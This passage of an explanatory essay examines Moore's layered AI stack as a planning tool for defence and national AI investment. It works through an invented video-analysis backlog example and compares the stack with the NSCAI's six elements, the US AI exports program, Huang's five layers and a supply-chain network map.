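Carbonell's recommendations were nonetheless similar to Moore's. He wanted more money for the government agencies that fund AI research, more undergraduate programs, a national AI center and measures to keep professors in universities. He also suggested charging companies about $30,000 for each of 100,000 additional visas for skilled workers. That would raise $3 billion a year, enough for some 30,000 scholarships at $100,000 each. Neither man's scheme has a category for talent, so their shared emphasis on it probably came from watching companies hire away their colleagues.

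In written answers after the hearing, Carbonell added that salary was only part of the reason professors left, and that research funding and facilities also mattered. If Carbonell was right, Moore also left a gap in his plan for talent by not requesting hardware, since a professor who can't get enough computing time at a university has one more reason to join a company.

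## Planning defence and national investment

In the 2018 SPIE paper, Moore and colleagues argued that the stack helps defence planners "visualize, plan, and prioritize" investments, both in technology that companies already sell and in research that might produce something new. The goal was asymmetric capability, an advantage that an opponent can't easily match.

Visualizing investment is easy, because a planner can look for layers with no projects, as a dean can. The order of the layers also helps somewhat with planning, since there is little point in buying software to compare options before anything can supply it with facts. Prioritizing is much harder, as it is for a dean deciding which of two gaps to fill.

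The paper's example is full-motion video, continuous footage such as an aircraft might record over a road. Moore and colleagues pointed out that this footage often comes from platforms and sensors designed decades before recent advances in computer vision. A military can't replace all of these quickly, so many of the improvements have to come from layers above the camera. Moore and colleagues wanted software to help analyse the video, so that deployed soldiers would know more about their surroundings and could decide faster.

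### An invented example: too much video

Suppose a unit records 1,000 hours of video a week and its analysts have 100 hours a week to watch it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A detector picks out footage that may matter, and flags 20% of the total. Reviewing the flagged footage would take

1,000 hours × 20% = 200 hours

which is twice the time the analysts have. The table shows what a planner might buy.

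| Purchase | Layer | Review time needed | Analyst time | Flagged video left unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 200 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Chips that run the detector twice as fast | Computing | 200 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| A detector that flags half as much | Machine learning | 100 hours | 100 hours | None |
| Software that puts urgent clips first | Decision support | 200 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours, mostly less urgent |
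| A viewer that halves the time per clip | Human-AI interaction | 100 hours | 100 hours | None |
| Twice as many analyst hours | None | 200 hours | 200 hours | None |

Faster chips don't help here because the detector already processes all the video. They would help if it could process only 400 hours a week. It would then flag 80 hours, leaving the analysts 20 spare hours while 600 hours of video went unexamined. Faster chips would be worth buying until the detector could process 500 hours, when the flagged video would fill the analysts' time. They might also help indirectly by making it possible to run a larger, more accurate detector.

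A detector strict enough to halve the flagged video may also drop footage that matters. Suppose the current detector catches 10 important hours, and analysts have time to watch only a random half of what it flags. They will see about 5 of those hours. They can watch everything the stricter detector flags, so they will see more important footage if it still catches more than 5 of the 10 hours. If it catches 8, they will see about 3 more than before, even though the detector drops 2 that were previously flagged.

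The stack is useful here as a checklist of places where the bottleneck may lie. To find the bottleneck, the planner has to measure how much video the detector processes, how much it flags, how much of the important footage it catches and how fast the analysts work. Even then, the planner needs prices, because the stack gives no rate of return. If an analyst costs $80 an hour, doubling the analyst hours would cost

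100 hours × 52 weeks × $80 = $416,000 a year

so a better detector would have to cost less than that to be the cheaper solution.

The cheapest fix could also lie outside the stack. A planner who looked only for gaps between layers could easily miss a shortage of analysts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), which advised the White House on national AI policy, argued that the bottlenecks in getting value from AI are increasingly human, because people have to fit the systems into complex work and check what they produce.

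### How the idea spread through defence

Keith Shane Shaneman, the SPIE paper's third author, presented the stack at a special operations symposium in February 2019. He was then Carnegie Mellon's director of strategic government research for defence and intelligence. Most of his slides are about how fast AI was changing. One, apparently comparing computers from 2008 and 2013, lists annual power costs of $628,992 and $4,193, a 150-fold difference.

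His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no records of human games. After 3 days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was better than every earlier version.

This fits Shaneman's claim that an innovation in one layer affects the others, because a new learning method removed the need for a collection of data. But Go is a poor guide to spending on video. The rules of Go determine what happens after each move, so a computer can generate as many practice games as its owner can afford. No comparable rules determine what people and vehicles do on a road, so a video detector will probably still need a lot of real footage.

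MacCalman put the stack to more practical use in his plan for the Army's test command. The command had traditionally tested a platform, such as a vehicle, one subsystem at a time. Staff often put the results in a spreadsheet, wrote a report and then discarded the data. MacCalman argued that the command now had to test connected systems with embedded AI, and he used the layers to list what testers would find above the platform and its network. Because these layers interact, he wanted the command to test continuously and keep what it learned.

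This plan uses the stack to describe the equipment under test. The stack also helped explain why the command needed to change, but MacCalman grouped the changes under four other headings: workforce, infrastructure, digital capabilities and processes. He also listed eight jobs that the new kind of evaluation would need. Some of them, such as data engineer and machine learning engineer, correspond roughly to layers of the stack. The data labeler, who marks examples so that a program can learn from them, is one of those that don't.

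The command's evaluators spent their time watching hours of footage and reading hundreds or even thousands of incident reports, while much of the data from test instruments went unused. To address this, MacCalman used a different sequence of steps: describing what happened in a test, explaining it, predicting results, recommending further tests and finally automating the work. This sequence is probably more useful to a manager who wants to save evaluators' time, because each step replaces some human effort.

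### The NSCAI's six elements

The NSCAI, which advised the president and Congress on AI and national security, wrote in its final report that success with AI depends on related elements "that can be envisioned as a stack". The footnote cites both the SPIE paper and a 2019 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research center, so Moore's diagram may not have been the commission's only model.

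The commission named six elements. The table compares them with the nine-layer version of Moore's stack and lists at least one major recommendation for each from NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*. The matches are inferred because the commission didn't arrange its recommendations by element.

| NSCAI element | Nearest layers in Moore's stack | Related recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | None | An academy for government technologists, a civilian digital reserve, thousands of fellowships and easier immigration for skilled workers |
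| Data | Massive data management | Open training data and an open knowledge network for researchers |
| Hardware | Computing and devices | Stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips |
| Algorithms | Machine learning, modeling and probably decision support and planning | Double non-defence spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Applications | Human-AI interaction and autonomy | Make the military ready to use AI by 2025, and adopt AI throughout intelligence work |
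| Integration | None | Build a common digital infrastructure for the military by 2025 |

The NSCAI added talent and integration to Moore's stack. It put talent first because people create and manage everything else. It described integration as connecting AI to existing data flows, decision processes and old equipment, and warned that organizations had historically underestimated this work. Both additions make sense for a government, which has to hire people and can rarely start with new equipment. They also address two concerns that Moore had raised at Carnegie Mellon but had not included in his diagram.

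Merging the layers is a bigger loss. "Algorithms" covers both the video detector and a program that decides where to send the aircraft next, so the commission's stack wouldn't help a planner choose between them. The stack also gives up the strict order of dependence. Talent and integration are at opposite ends of the list, but a project needs both from start to finish.

The six elements probably did not shape the commission's priorities. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), commissioners based their recommendations on four pillars: leadership, talent, hardware and investment in innovation. NSCAI's *The Final Report* also covers the elements unevenly, with two of its 16 chapters about talent, one about microelectronics and none devoted to data or algorithms. Other chapters cover subjects that are in neither stack, such as patents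 and export controls.

The spending targets didn't come from the stack either. The commission wanted funding for non-defence AI research to double each year to $32 billion in 2026, which implies $16 billion in 2025, $8 billion in 2024 and $4 billion in 2023. The federal government invested about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's target, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Private investment in AI had exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported.

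### Moore's part in the report, and after it

Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, had nominated Moore to the commission, according to the NSCAI. Moore was back at Google when the commissioners approved the report in March 2021. He and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported.

Chapter 2 covers the military's digital foundations, and chapter 11 covers research spending and a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, so the conflict of interest is clear. Defense One quotes no explanation from Moore, but reports that Horvitz had stayed out of recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. The recommendations listed above for data, algorithms and integration come from these two chapters, so presenting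 them as Moore's own program would be wrong.

It is also unclear who wrote the passage about the stack. Moore may have suggested it, or a member of staff may have found the SPIE paper. Later in the same chapter, the NSCAI quotes a 2019 article by Moore in *Harvard Business Review*, but to make a different point, that people should now ask what AI can do for them instead of how it works.

There seems to be no public example of Moore using the stack after he left Carnegie Mellon, though he may have used it privately at Google or US Central Command. Its known uses after 2018 are by other people. When the commission approved its report, his reported comments were about facial recognition and Chinese surveillance. Carnegie Mellon may also have stopped using the stack. The university's 2025 advice covers robotics, computing power, the electric grid, safety and training, but doesn't arrange them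 by layer.

### Stacks in policy since 2025

Moore's AI stack classifies the jobs within a system, while more recent AI stacks mostly classify products, suppliers and the dependencies between them. The difference matters because a government can have a supplier for every layer and still have a system that works badly.

The clearest case is a US program to promote exports. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* cites a presidential order titled "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". Groups of companies put together packages for foreign buyers. Each package has to include five layers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026):

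- hardware
- data pipelines and labeling systems
- AI models and systems
- security for those models and systems
- applications

In return, the government may promote the package abroad, help with access to federal financing and give the companies priority in discussions of export controls. Here the layers affect who can apply, because a chip company with no security product has to find a partner first.

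They don't determine which groups win. CyberScoop reported that senior officials would judge proposals by the "national interest", and that the department did not intend to rank them or use a fixed scoring formula. The International Trade Administration (2026) announced in July that it had received 78 applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that by November the department had chosen 33 consortia and the program had a new name, American SI Exports. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

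Completeness is also a doubtful measure of whether a package deserves support. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A package with all five layers may be one that would have sold without help. The U.S. Department of Commerce plans a second kind of consortium, formed for a particular deal, that needs only the layers the deal requires. This seems sensible, since a country that already has data centres might want only models and security.

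Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, uses a different set of five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, calls this the industry's description of a structure it dominates. Energy is the important addition, because Moore's stack leaves out power stations and grid connections. However, Huang's list has no layer for data, and its single "models" layer removes most of the distinctions between learning, modeling and planning.

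The same five layers can support very different policies. Garrido Merchán argues that a few firms own most of each layer, and proposes shared infrastructure that companies and governments could pay for without gaining control in proportion to their payments. He concedes that this works only if users can replace their suppliers, which may not currently be possible for chip manufacturing.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) replace the layers with a network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Each point is an organization, and each link is a relationship such as supplying chips, investing money or owning a company. They started from 36 developers of large AI models, searched for public documents month by month, and had a language model extract the relationships. The result covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organizations.

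A network can contain loops, which a stack can't show. For example, a chip company might invest in a model developer that spends the money on the company's chips, so that each depends on the other. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their map has gaps, because public documents omit private deals and their coverage is best around the large developers they started with.

The table lists a purchase that might follow from each scheme for the unit with too much video. The purchases are inferences from what the schemes include.

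| Scheme | What it sorts | What a planner might fund |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's stack | Jobs within a system | A detector with fewer false alarms, or a faster viewer |
| NSCAI's stack | Resources and work that a country needs | More analysts, and engineers to connect new software to old sensors |
| US export program | Parts of a product for sale | A complete package, with security, that an ally could buy |
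| Huang's layers | Industrial inputs and products | Electricity, chips and data centres |
| Map by Cen and colleagues | Organizations and their links | A second supplier where the unit relies on one |

For this week's backlog, the planner should start with Moore's stack and the number of analysts. The supply map becomes useful when the unit chooses a new detector. The unit might sign contracts with two detector companies so that one can take over if the other fails, which gives the machine learning layer of Moore's stack a backup. But if both companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, one failure there could stop both detectors, so the planner would also need to pay for a second provider.
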